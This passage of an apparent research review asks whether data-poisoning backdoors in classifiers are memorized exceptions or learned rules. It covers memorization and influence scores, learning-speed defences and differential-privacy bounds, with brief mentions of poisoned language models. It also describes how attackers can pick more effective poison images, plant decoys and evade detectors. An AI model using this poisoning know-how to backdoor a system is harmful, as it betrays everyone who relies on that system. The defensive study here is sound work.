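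It doesn't seem to spread much beyond that. In the dog and fish experiment, each attack lowered test accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on average, a net loss of about two of the 1,099 test images, one of which was the target. Geiping and colleagues report a drop of around 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, or about ten of its 10,000 test images. These are net figures, so newly correct predictions could offset some new errors, but they rule out any large effect on the target's class. The reach is similar to that of Feldman and Zhang's memorized examples.

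Targeted poisoning is thus not purely memorized, if that means it affects only the exact target, but the way it spreads is compatible with a stored exception. In the car experiment, the network's earlier layers were frozen, so training on the poison could not have taught them that two views show the same car. The exception spread through any similarity between the views that those layers already represented. In contrast, Carlini and Terzis's models learned from the poisoned data to treat otherwise unrelated pictures with the checkerboard patch as similar.

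## Memorization and self-influence scores of poisoned samples

If a network stores its poisoned examples as exceptions, each one should have a high memorization score, as a single mislabelled frog image does. This is hard to test because calculating exact scores for a whole dataset takes too much compute, and the faster substitutes measure slightly different things.

### Four estimators

Leave-one-out retraining follows the definition directly, by training many models with the example and many without it. Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating one score with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs. Scoring 50,000 examples this way with σ = 0.1 would take about five million runs.

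Feldman and Zhang's subsampling estimator computes every score from the same set of models, each trained on a random 70% of the dataset. They needed only 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. For each example, the estimator compares the models trained with it to the models trained without it. The result approximates the example's score in a random training set 70% as large as the full dataset. If the full dataset has 500 poisoned images, a typical subset has about 350.

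Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, need no retraining. They estimate how much the loss (the model's error measure) on an example z′ would rise if z had been missing from the training set:

influence of z on z′ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights of the trained model, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and n is the number of training examples. The approximation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex training loss, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex.

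TracIn, a method by Pruthi and colleagues, follows the training process instead. Whenever a training step uses z, TracIn credits z with the resulting fall in the loss on z′. In practice, researchers approximate this from a few saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) ≈ sum over checkpoints t of η_t × ∇L(z; θ_t) · ∇L(z′; θ_t)

Here θ_t are the weights at checkpoint t and η_t is the learning rate. The score measures how much training on z helped with z′, but not what would have happened without z, because other examples might have helped just as much. Setting z′ = z gives the self-influence score. The dot product is then the squared length of the gradient, so an example scores highly if fitting it kept requiring large corrections.

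All of these estimates vary between training runs, some of them widely. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, compared scores from pairs of small digit-recognition networks that differed only in their initial weights. The correlation between the paired scores was 0.78 for the checkpoint version of TracIn, 0.04 for leave-one-out retraining and 0.02 for influence functions. A single retrained model is therefore very weak evidence about an example.

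### One poisoned image among 500

Suppose networks almost always fit the images they train on, and a poisoned image left out of training gets the attacker's label as often as any new image with the red square. The invented figures below show what would follow for three poison counts.

| Poison count | Attacker's label on a poisoned image in the training set | On the same image when left out | Its memorization score | Effect of one poisoned image on new triggered images | Effect of all the poison on new triggered images |
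|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 20 | 98% | 46% | 0.52 | 4 points | 48 points |
| 500 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 | 0 points | 97 points |

A poisoned image has a score near one if it is the only one in the training set, and so does the only mislabelled copy of a target in targeted poisoning. When the training set has 500 poisoned images, removing one changes nothing, but removing all of them lowers the attack success rate from 99% to 2%.

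The individual score measures how the model changes when one poisoned example is removed and all the others are kept, while group influence measures how it changes when all the poisoned examples are removed together.

The effect of one poisoned image on new triggered images should peak near the poison count at which the attack starts to work. This effect is the slope of the curve that Khaddaj and colleagues use to define a feature's strength. The memorization score should instead be high for the first few poisoned images and fall as the attack starts to work. An example that the model never fits has a memorization score of zero, so the score would peak near the same count only if the network failed to fit isolated poisoned images, for instance because of strong regularization.

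A low score is not evidence of a rule, because stored exceptions can also score low. Chen and colleagues attacked a face recognition system with five noisy copies of one photograph, which is about as close to a stored exception as a poisoning attack can be. Yet each copy should have a score near zero, because removing it would leave the other four. K and Søgaard describe a geometric version of the problem, in which two neighbouring points hold a decision boundary in place. Removing either point barely moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely.

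### Searching for 20 poisoned images

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put a trigger on 20 CIFAR-10 training images. They used influence functions to rank the roughly 50,000 training images by their effect on 20 triggered test images. Only 2 of the 20 poisoned images were among the top 190. A random ranking would have put 0.08 of them there on average, so the method did better than chance, but about 99% of the top 190 images were clean.

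Lin and colleagues also measured the effects directly by training 39 models, each with a different image left out, covering all the poisoned images and some clean ones. Many of the poisoned images had effects nearly as small as those of clean images. The researchers conclude that even a more precise estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not identify the poisoned images. They trained only one model per omitted image, so some of this result could be noise between training runs.

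Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of redundancy. They poisoned 50 images and trained models on random subsets of the whole dataset. The models' confidence in the attacker's label for a triggered test image rose from near zero to near one as the subsets grew from about 10% to 50% of the dataset, or from about 5 to 25 poisoned images. Larger subsets had no further effect, so about 25 poisoned images worked as well as 50. The clean data shrank in the same proportion, so these counts might not apply to a full-sized training set.

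Lin and colleagues designed their own estimator around this problem. The average marginal effect of an example z is

AME(z) = average of U(S with z) − U(S), over random training subsets S that leave out z

Here U(S) is the score that a model trained on S gives the attacker's label on a triggered test image. The subsets vary in size, so some contain few enough poisoned images for one more to affect the score. A sparse regression then estimates the effects of all the examples jointly, assuming that most are zero.

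With about 2,500 models, the estimator found 59% of the poisoned images in the 20-image attack, and 95% of the images it selected were poisoned. In the 50-image attack, it found 54% of the poisoned images, and 97% of those it selected were poisoned. Fine-tuning more models from the original one, instead of training each from scratch, raised the share of poisoned images found to 65% in the 20-image attack and 87% in the 50-image attack.

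The range of subset sizes strongly affected detection. When every subset contained half the data, the estimator found only 3% of the 50 poisoned images, though this test also used half as many models. Each subset still contained about 25 poisoned images, enough for the attack to work without any particular one. Feldman and Zhang's estimator would leave about 35 in each subset, so it should have the same problem.

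These experiments measure the influence of poisoned images on triggered test images, not each poisoned image's influence on itself. They test redundancy well, but they don't provide the memorization scores needed to test the exception view's prediction.

Other searches have had mixed results. K and Søgaard added a trigger to 100 zeros in a set of 1,000 handwritten digits and labelled them "1". They averaged influence scores over 20 models, and every method they tested gave the poisoned training images more influence on triggered test images than the clean training images had. When they repeated this with handwritten letters, only the TracIn variants and a method based on the angle between gradients succeeded.

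The influence of poisoned samples also depends on how flexible the model is. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) describes image classifiers trained on data that was 10% poisoned. Many of the seven training images with the most influence on a test prediction contained the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when strong regularization kept it simple. This fits Manoj and Blum's argument that a backdoor needs spare capacity.

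*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions detect poisoned instructions well when all of them share one trigger, but become significantly less accurate as the number of different triggers grows. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of training and test examples, remains fairly accurate.

### Why gradient-based scores miss poison

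Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trace many of these failures to a bias they call the low-loss penalty. Influence functions and TracIn both multiply by the gradient of the training example, which shrinks as the model fits the example better. For the usual classification loss, the gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the example's label. This factor is 0.0001 for a poisoned frog that the network labels "airplane" with probability 0.9999, and 0.1 for a clean airplane with p = 0.9. The factor is therefore a thousand times larger for the clean image, regardless of how either image relates to the trigger.

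Redundancy makes this worse because each poisoned example helps the model fit the others. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that the gradients of poisoned examples shrink as the number of poisoned examples increases. The other 499 images therefore lower both a poisoned image's leave-one-out score and its gradient-based score, but through different mechanisms.

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the bias with a deliberately easy case. They trained networks to distinguish 5,000 frogs from 5,000 airplanes and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the 150 images clearly determined the result. Yet no standard method consistently ranked them among the five most influential images for a new zero, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

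Their solution, renormalization, divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score that they call GAS:

GAS(z, z′) = sum over checkpoints t of η_t × cos(∇L(z; θ_t), ∇L(z′; θ_t))

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on two backdoors and two targeted attacks. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. A random ranking would score about the poisoned share of the data, which is 0.015 for the image backdoor. Each range covers several versions of the attack.

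| Attack | Poisoned examples | Influence functions | TracIn with checkpoints | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor (burst of noise) | 21–28 per digit, in about 3,000 recordings | 0.35–0.85 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Image backdoor (altered pixels or faint noise) | 150 of 10,000 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.26–0.81 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Targeted text poisoning | 50 in about 67,000 | below 0.01 | 0.01–0.63 | 0.98–1.00 |
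| Targeted image poisoning | 50 of 25,000 | 0.07–0.15 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.85–0.96 |

GAS works because it measures whether training on an example pushes the weights in the direction that would produce the attacker's label on the test input, rather than predicting the effect of removing the example. Another 499 examples pushing the same way don't reduce that agreement. The results were also stable when Hammoudeh and Lowd varied the amount of poison, though they tested only poison counts at which the attack succeeded at least half the time.

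GAS identifies which examples act together, but a high value doesn't show whether the network learned a rule from them or memorized them as exceptions. Targeted poisoning, which has no trigger for the network to learn as a rule, scores about as highly as the backdoors.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, also look beyond each example's effect on one output. They examine its influence on the model's parameters and look for poisoned examples that form a separate group. Across eight backdoor attacks, a standard measure of separation was on average 122% higher for these influences than for the network's internal representations. Detection based on influences left an average attack success rate of 3.8%, compared with 47.2% for detection based on representations. Poisoned examples can stand out if they change the parameters in similar ways, even when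 the backdoor doesn't depend on any one of them.

### Removing part of the poison

A researcher who can find a group of poisoned examples can measure the group's influence directly by retraining without it. To find such examples, Li, Li and colleagues (*Delta-Influence*, 2024) start from one misclassified test image. They assign it a random label, alter the image by blurring, rotating or other changes, and record how each training example's influence on it changes. The influence of poisoned examples falls consistently, while that of clean ones shows no clear trend.

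In a CIFAR-10 dataset with 500 patched images, this method found 99% of the poisoned images, and 18% of the images it flagged were poisoned. A modern version of influence functions found 67%, and only 3% of the images it flagged were poisoned. If images were flagged at random, 1% of them would be poisoned.

Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Goel and colleagues in which removing a random half of the patched images did not eliminate the backdoor, but removing all of them did. In their own experiments, a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern over the whole image was even more persistent, disappearing only after they removed nearly all the poisoned images.

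Targeted poisoning gave a very different result. Li and colleagues used the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*, also with 500 altered images. The attack never succeeded when they retrained without the 97 altered images their method had flagged, but always succeeded when they removed the other 403 instead. The comparison is flawed because the first retraining also left out over 2,800 clean images that the method had flagged, while the second kept them. Still, the result agrees with Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's finding that about 40 of the 500 images can be enough for such an attack.

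The patched images are largely interchangeable, since they all contain the same patch. This is what one would expect if the network learns the trigger from whichever images contain it. The gradient-matching attack, however, depends on a minority of the altered images, and the rest can't replace them.

### Mislabelled images without a trigger

Randomly mislabelled images show what isolated exceptions look like. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measure how sharply the loss curves around each training image. They add a small random change to the image and calculate how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels changes. High curvature means that the network treats the image differently from slightly changed versions of it. The measure agrees well with Feldman and Zhang's scores (cosine similarity of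 0.82 on CIFAR-100) and requires training only one network.

Garg and colleagues changed the labels of 500 random CIFAR-10 images (1%) and trained a network until it fitted them. A mislabelled image had higher curvature than a clean one 97% of the time. With 5,000 mislabelled images, the figure was still 93%.

The red-square dataset has nearly as many mislabelled images as Garg and colleagues' dataset, but its mislabelled images share a trigger, so each new one makes the others less exceptional. In Garg and colleagues' dataset the wrong labels are unrelated, so adding more just creates more exceptions. *Backdoor Smoothing* found that networks' decisions are unusually smooth around triggered inputs, which also contrasts with the sharp curvature around random label errors, although the two studies measured different quantities. A fairer comparison would measure the curvature of the same 500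 mislabelled images with and without the square.

Even for isolated errors, the scores depend on the network. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, changed 10% of the labels in several image datasets. For each mislabelled image, they compared the predictions of models that had trained on it with those of models that had not. The differences were consistently large in networks with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, but varied much more in networks without it. A low score for a poisoned example could therefore partly reflect the choice of network.

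### Manipulated scores and a missing measurement

Data suppliers can also manipulate the scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) considers a market in which sellers earn more for examples with high memorization scores. A seller can raise the scores by replacing images with their pseudoinverses, a generalization of the matrix inverse that turns a small change in the input into a large change in the output. The seller doesn't need to know how the buyer estimates memorization. The paper also proves that the more accurate a learning algorithm is, the harder it is to rule out such high-scoring examples, unless the algorithm satisfies a stability guarantee equivalent to differential privacy.

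An attacker planting a backdoor would usually want the poison to have low scores. Adding more poisoned examples should lower them without any special technique. The attacker could also plant high-scoring decoys, so that a defender who discarded the most memorized examples would remove those instead. GAS seems harder to evade. When Hammoudeh and Lowd optimized targeted poison to lower its GAS values, the values fell by only 7%, while the attack's success rate fell by 19%.

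No study appears to have reported Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores for triggered examples across a range of poison counts. The experiment would be straightforward but would take a lot of compute. Researchers could poison CIFAR-10 with 1, 5, 20, 100 and 500 red-square images, train a few thousand models on random subsets of each version, and compare the scores with the attack success rate. They could already compute scores for about 250 poisoned images from the 100,000 models that Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random halves of the red-square dataset.

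If the scores stayed high at 500 poisoned images, the network would be storing each image separately, as the simplest exception view predicts. If they fell as the attack success rate rose, training on some poisoned images would be helping the network predict the labels of the others, through either a rule or a nearest-neighbour memory.

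## How fast poisoned samples are learned and forgotten

Memorization scores compare finished models, and reliable scores take thousands of training runs. Another test is the order in which a network learns its training examples, which we can record in a single run. Networks usually fit regular examples early and exceptions late. If poisoned samples are exceptions, a network should learn them late and keep forgetting them.

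### Why exceptions usually come late

This expectation goes back to Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), who compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network for one pass through the training set (one epoch) from 100 random starts. With real data, the network got many of the same examples right almost every time, which suggests it had already learned simple patterns those examples share. With noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty. When a dataset contained both, the network learned the patterns first and memorized the noise later.

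The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this to how gradients combine. Examples that share a pattern and a label push the weights in the same direction, so their gradients add up, while examples with unrelated wrong labels push in conflicting directions and their gradients largely cancel.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, added frequent forgetting as a second sign of an exception. A forgetting event occurs when a network misclassifies a training example that it classified correctly at an earlier check. On CIFAR-10, 31% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels, the most forgotten images were mislabelled ones, and no mislabelled image stayed learned throughout training. Images learned late also tended to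 be forgotten more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.56).

### Poisoned samples that come first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern for backdoors. They tried nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the images, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean training images. The loss on poisoned images fell faster in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. When the trigger was a fixed patch, the loss on poisoned images fell faster the more images they poisoned.

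These curves are harder to interpret for clean-label attacks because the network can fit those images without using the trigger. The loss on triggered images from other classes would be a better measure.

Li, Koren and colleagues built a defence on the difference in speed. For the first 20 epochs, they replace each example's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, where γ = 0.5

Training then lowers an example's loss as usual when it is above 0.5, but raises it when it is below. The loss on clean examples stays near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned examples falls so fast that it ends up below the threshold anyway. The defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and later trains the network to get them wrong. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 8% without reducing average accuracy on clean data.

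The defence needs the threshold because the difference in loss doesn't last. In a test with 10% of the training images poisoned, only 26% of the 500 lowest-loss images after 20 epochs were poisoned when training used the ordinary loss, compared with all 500 when it used the threshold. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, also found that some clean images end up with losses as low as poisoned ones. Their defence repeatedly retrains a model on the lowest-loss images, which strengthens the backdoor until the model separates poisoned images from clean ones more reliably. After they removed the images it flagged, attack success rates were below 2% in every test.

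The unlearning step in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* is stronger evidence for a shared rule than the speed of learning. The defender unlearns 500 poisoned images while about 4,500 others remain in the training data with the attacker's label. After this step, the trigger largely stopped working on new images. If the network had stored 5,000 separate exceptions, unlearning a tenth of them should have left most of the rest intact. Li, Koren and colleagues don't report whether the network still gave the other 4,500 images the attacker's label.

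### Why poisoned gradients point the same way

*BackdoorBench* repeats the comparison with different amounts of poison and different trigger strengths. Two of its attacks use a trigger that covers the whole picture. Blended mixes in a second image, and SIG adds a faint wave pattern. In most settings, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and a larger share of poisoned images or a stronger trigger made it fall faster still.

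To explain this, the study measures how well gradients agree, using the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For one weight and a set of examples, it is

GSNR = (mean gradient)² / (variance of the gradients)

If three poisoned images have gradients of 2, 3 and 4 for some weight, their mean is 3 and their variance is 0.67, so the ratio of the squared mean to the variance is 13.5. Three clean images with gradients of −3, 0 and 6 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 14, so their ratio is 0.07. In the Blended attack, poisoned images had a much higher average ratio than clean ones at every share of poisoned images and every trigger strength, especially in the early epochs. Poisoned images also had larger gradients.

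*BackdoorBench* attributes the agreement between the poisoned images' gradients to their shared target class, since poisoned images all push towards one label while clean images push towards ten. It attributes the size of the gradients to the fact that the poisoned images look very different but must all end up in the same class. Neither explanation involves the trigger. Comparing the gradients of triggered images with those of frogs, trucks and horses labelled "airplane" without a red square would show how much of the agreement comes from the square, because both groups would share a target class.

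When only 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images, was poisoned, the poisoned images' gradients were still large and still agreed with each other, but their combined effect on the weights was weak because there were so few of them. In batches of 128 images, a poisoned image would appear about once every eight batches, compared with about 13 in every batch when 10% of the images are poisoned.

Forgetting followed the same pattern. *BackdoorBench* measured the share of images for which the network's prediction matched the label in one epoch but not in the next. For poisoned images, this share fell as the attacker added more poisoned images or strengthened the trigger. It dropped below the share for clean images only when there were enough poisoned images and the trigger was strong enough.

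### Triggers that are learned slowly

BadNets, which uses a small fixed patch, was an exception. In *BackdoorBench*, the loss on BadNets images fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, although the attack eventually had a high success rate. The study suggests that the patch is too small to withstand data augmentation, which randomly changes each image during training. Li, Koren and colleagues trained without augmentation and found that the network learned BadNets images quickly, which fits this explanation. But the two studies also used different networks, and neither reports results for the same attack both with and without augmentation.

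In this exception, the patch worked on new images, so the network had learned something general about it, though slowly. Late learning therefore does not prove that a network has stored its poisoned samples one by one.

A moderate change in the amount of poison can also change whether poisoned or clean samples are learned first. *BackdoorBench* applied the *Anti-Backdoor Learning* defence to a clean-label attack. The defence set aside 500 images, all of them poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10% and none when it was 5%. If these percentages refer to the whole dataset, 10% is every image in the target class, so the trigger would perfectly predict the label.

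How early a network learns poisoned samples seems to reflect how easy the trigger is to learn from the available examples. The network learns a strong trigger on thousands of images before it can tell a deer from a horse. A faint trigger, or one on only a few dozen images, provides little shared evidence, so the poisoned samples behave like exceptions until there are enough of them.

This fits Seddik and Seddik's result that a stronger trigger can make up for a smaller share of poisoned samples, especially in a model that can learn a feature for the trigger. Their derivation for feature learning assumes a feature that already points towards the trigger. When training chose the feature instead, its overlap with the trigger was 60–95% of the maximum, so training largely aligned the feature with the trigger without that assumption.

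### Learning curves that don't measure time

*Backdoor Learning Curves* defines learning speed differently. It increases the weight β given to the poison from 0 to 1 and finds the model parameters w that minimize

L(clean data) + β × L(poisoned data) + λ × Ω(w)

Here L is the loss, Ω(w) is a penalty on large parameters, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test images falls as β increases. The learning slope is the curve's steepness at β = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that a little poison has a large effect.

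The curves were steeper for more flexible models, larger shares of poison, and larger or more visible triggers. The study also found settings in which a classifier was accurate on clean images but the backdoor failed. For a support vector machine with a curved boundary, these settings combined a strong penalty with a smooth boundary. Fewer settings had this effect when the trigger was larger or more visible.

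This result is consistent with both views. Arpit and colleagues found that regularization can hinder the memorization of noise without harming performance on real data, and here it blocks the backdoor in the same way. But regularization can also block a simple rule. Suppose a linear classifier must add s to its score whenever it detects a trigger of n pixels, each with a value of 1. The sum of squared weights is smallest when each pixel has a weight of s/n, which makes the sum s²/n. That is s²/9 for a 3 × 3 trigger and s²/36, a quarter as much, for a 6 × 6 trigger. A strong penalty on this sum could therefore rule out the small trigger and allow the large one, though both follow the same kind of rule. Images of a poisoned linear classifier's weights in the study do show high values in the corner where the trigger appears.

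The slope is less informative for large networks. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, had a slope of 0.9955 after 10 epochs with either 5% or 15% poison, but the attack success rate was 42% with 5% poison and 88% with 15%. The larger ResNet50 had a 72% attack success rate with 5% poison, which agrees with the finding that more complex models are more vulnerable.

### The samples that networks forget

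A backdoor may depend most on the poisoned samples that a network forgets most often. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, counted forgetting events for about 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and found that the network never forgot roughly 62% of them. Removing the most forgotten images weakened the attack more than removing random ones. Removing up to 60% of the images, starting with the least forgotten, had almost no effect on the attack.

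An attacker can use this to choose more effective poisoned images. Li, Xia and colleagues train on a set of poisoned images, keep those with the most forgetting events, replace the rest with new random ones, and repeat. A faster version first narrows the candidates to images whose loss gradient changes little when the trigger is added, and then needs only one round of selection. With 500 poisoned images, the faster version's selection reached an attack success rate of 92%, compared with 87% for a random selection.

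Even if the backdoor depends on its least regular examples, that is weak evidence for the exception view, because easy examples are redundant whether or not they contain a trigger. Toneva and colleagues found that a network stayed highly accurate after they removed a large share of the least forgotten ordinary images. The 62% is also hard to reconcile with isolated exceptions, because no randomly mislabelled image in their experiment stayed learned throughout, though the two studies used different networks.

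Hard examples may help because they force the network to respond more strongly to the trigger. If a photograph clearly shows a frog, the trigger has to outweigh a lot of evidence before the network labels it "airplane", and a response that strong should also work on new photographs. Li, Xia and colleagues found that an image's value to the attacker depends on how it interacts with the trigger, not on the image alone. In *BackdoorBench*, with 1% of the data poisoned, choosing the images that a clean model was least confident about worked less well than choosing at random.

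Adding more poisoned images increased the number of images the network never forgot roughly in proportion, but barely changed the number it forgot more than once. Once the network has enough examples to learn the trigger, it seems to fit most additional poisoned images easily, unlike additional images with unrelated wrong labels.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a two-layer shortcut from the input to the classifier of an image network and trained both branches together. In the early epochs, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate than the main branch but lower clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues explain that poisoned images share a trigger that a few neurons can link to the target label, so these images produce much larger gradients in the shortcut than in the main branch.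 After one epoch, the shortcut had grouped most BadNets images tightly, while the main branch still placed many of them near their true classes. A branch this simple is better suited to detecting a common pattern than to memorizing thousands of different photographs.

A network that learns the trigger early may still keep information about the rest of the image. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information a network's last hidden layer keeps about its inputs. In a BadNets attack, the layer kept more information about poisoned images than about clean ones, even late in training. They suggest that this is because the network encodes both the trigger and the original content. Another possible reason is that the poisoned images come from all ten classes, so they are easier to tell apart than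 images from one class.

Clean data can also determine whether a model learns the backdoor at all. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Every poisoned example contains the trigger, so only the clean examples show that the attacker's behaviour depends on it. The speed at which a model learns a backdoor therefore depends on the clean data as well as the poisoned samples.

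Forgetting can also mean losing a backdoor after the poison stops. Souly and colleagues put poison in five batches near the end of a language model's initial training, then continued training on clean text. The attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with each doubling of the clean training removing about the same number of percentage points. Researchers could test whether the backdoor fades like a rule or an exception by planting unrelated false facts in the same batches and comparing how quickly the model loses the facts and the backdoor.

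## Differentially private training as a test

Another way to test whether a backdoor depends on stored exceptions is to train the network in a way that makes exceptions hard to store. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training example barely changes the distribution of trained models. It was designed to protect people whose records appear in a dataset, but it limits the influence of a poisoned example in the same way. If a network labels a doctored frog "airplane" only because it trained on that image, private training should prevent this. The network should still learn a rule that thousands of examples support, because the rule depends little on any one of them. A backdoor that disappears under private training would therefore seem to be a memorized exception.

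This reasoning holds for one poisoned example. It fails for hundreds, because the guarantee weakens exponentially with the poison count.

### The guarantee for one example

A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The probabilities come from the random choices made in training. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ, often 0.00001, is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one example can make an outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

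This puts a ceiling on the memorization score. Let p be the probability that the model gives an example its label after training on it, and q the probability without it. With δ = 0, the definition requires p ≤ e^ε q. Applied to the opposite outcome, it also requires 1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p). The difference p − q is largest when both hold with equality, so

memorization score ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 the ceiling is 0.46, just under Feldman's suggested threshold of 0.5. If Feldman's long-tail theory is right, such a method must lose accuracy on rare kinds of example. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) cites evidence that private training does this, lowering accuracy most for underrepresented groups.

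### Clipping and noise

DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network with differential privacy, changes ordinary training in two steps. It first calculates a separate gradient g for each example in a batch and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit C, called the clipping norm:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g)

With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. DP-SGD then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier, and updates the weights. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee.

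Suppose m poisoned examples in a batch all push the weights in the same direction. After clipping, their combined push can still be as large as mC, while the noise in that direction stays at about σC. With σ = 1, one poisoned image can push about as hard as the noise, and 13 can push about 13 times as hard. This calculation is the same whether the 13 images share a trigger or are copies of one mislabelled photograph, because DP-SGD limits how much each example contributes regardless of what the network learns from it.

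### The bound for many poisoned examples

Group privacy extends the guarantee to k changed examples by applying the definition k times:

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^(kε) × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to derive a limit on what poisoning can achieve. The attacker's cost, C(θ) ≥ 0, measures how far a model θ is from what the attacker wants. J(D) is the expected cost after training on D, and D̃ is the poisoned dataset. With δ = 0, the proof has three steps.

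1. The expected value of any non-negative quantity is the integral of its tail probabilities, so J(D) = ∫ P[C(M(D)) > a] da, for a from 0 to infinity.
2. If D and D̃ differ in one example, each of these probabilities is at most e^ε times the corresponding one for D̃. Integrating gives J(D) ≤ e^ε J(D̃), or J(D̃) ≥ e^(−ε) J(D).
3. Changing k examples one at a time gives J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D).

For a trigger backdoor, let the cost be 0 when the model gives a triggered image the attacker's label and 1 when it doesn't. The table assumes that ε = 1 and δ = 0, and that an unpoisoned model gives 2% of triggered images the attacker's label. The last column also uses the limit in the other direction, which is that k poisoned examples can multiply the success rate by at most e^k.

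| Poison count | Share of the attacker's cost that must remain | Highest possible attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | practically none | practically 100% |

The guarantee is therefore useful against up to three poisoned examples but almost useless against more, and most trigger backdoors use dozens or hundreds. To limit the success rate of the backdoor created by the 500 red-square images to 40%, a defender would need ε = 0.006.

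A positive δ weakens the limit further. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the lower bound on the cost reaches zero at 13 poisoned examples.

More careful accounting helps a little. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tracks the whole trade-off between ε and δ instead of a single pair, and finds that in its settings the noise in DP-SGD acts much like one Gaussian. Under that approximation, with the same ε and δ, the highest possible success rate is about 73% for ten poisoned examples but over 99.9% for twenty. The study also certifies models against poison and a trigger together, provided the trigger changes the test image only slightly. In one experiment with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the change can have a length of at most 0.2, whereas turning four black pixels white, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of length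 2.

Ma and colleagues tested their bound on logistic and ridge regression, with noise added to the training objective or to the finished model. They used no neural networks or triggers. In an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, changing ten points brought the model little closer to the attacker's goal, but the attacks improved steadily as the number rose from 20 to 100. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, also with ε = 0.1, the attack pushed a private model towards classifying ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. At ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records greatly raised the predicted quality of a poor wine.

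The attacks never did as well as the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the bound is too pessimistic because it does not account for how the particular learner works.

### Private training against single targets

Targeted instance poisoning should suit the test best, because a few poisoned examples can be enough for the attack to work. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) varied clipping and noise separately. They first tested the feature-collision attack from *Poison Frogs* with a single poisoned example. On a logistic regression model of customers' purchases, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%. On CIFAR-10 it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the network also lost nearly half of its clean accuracy.

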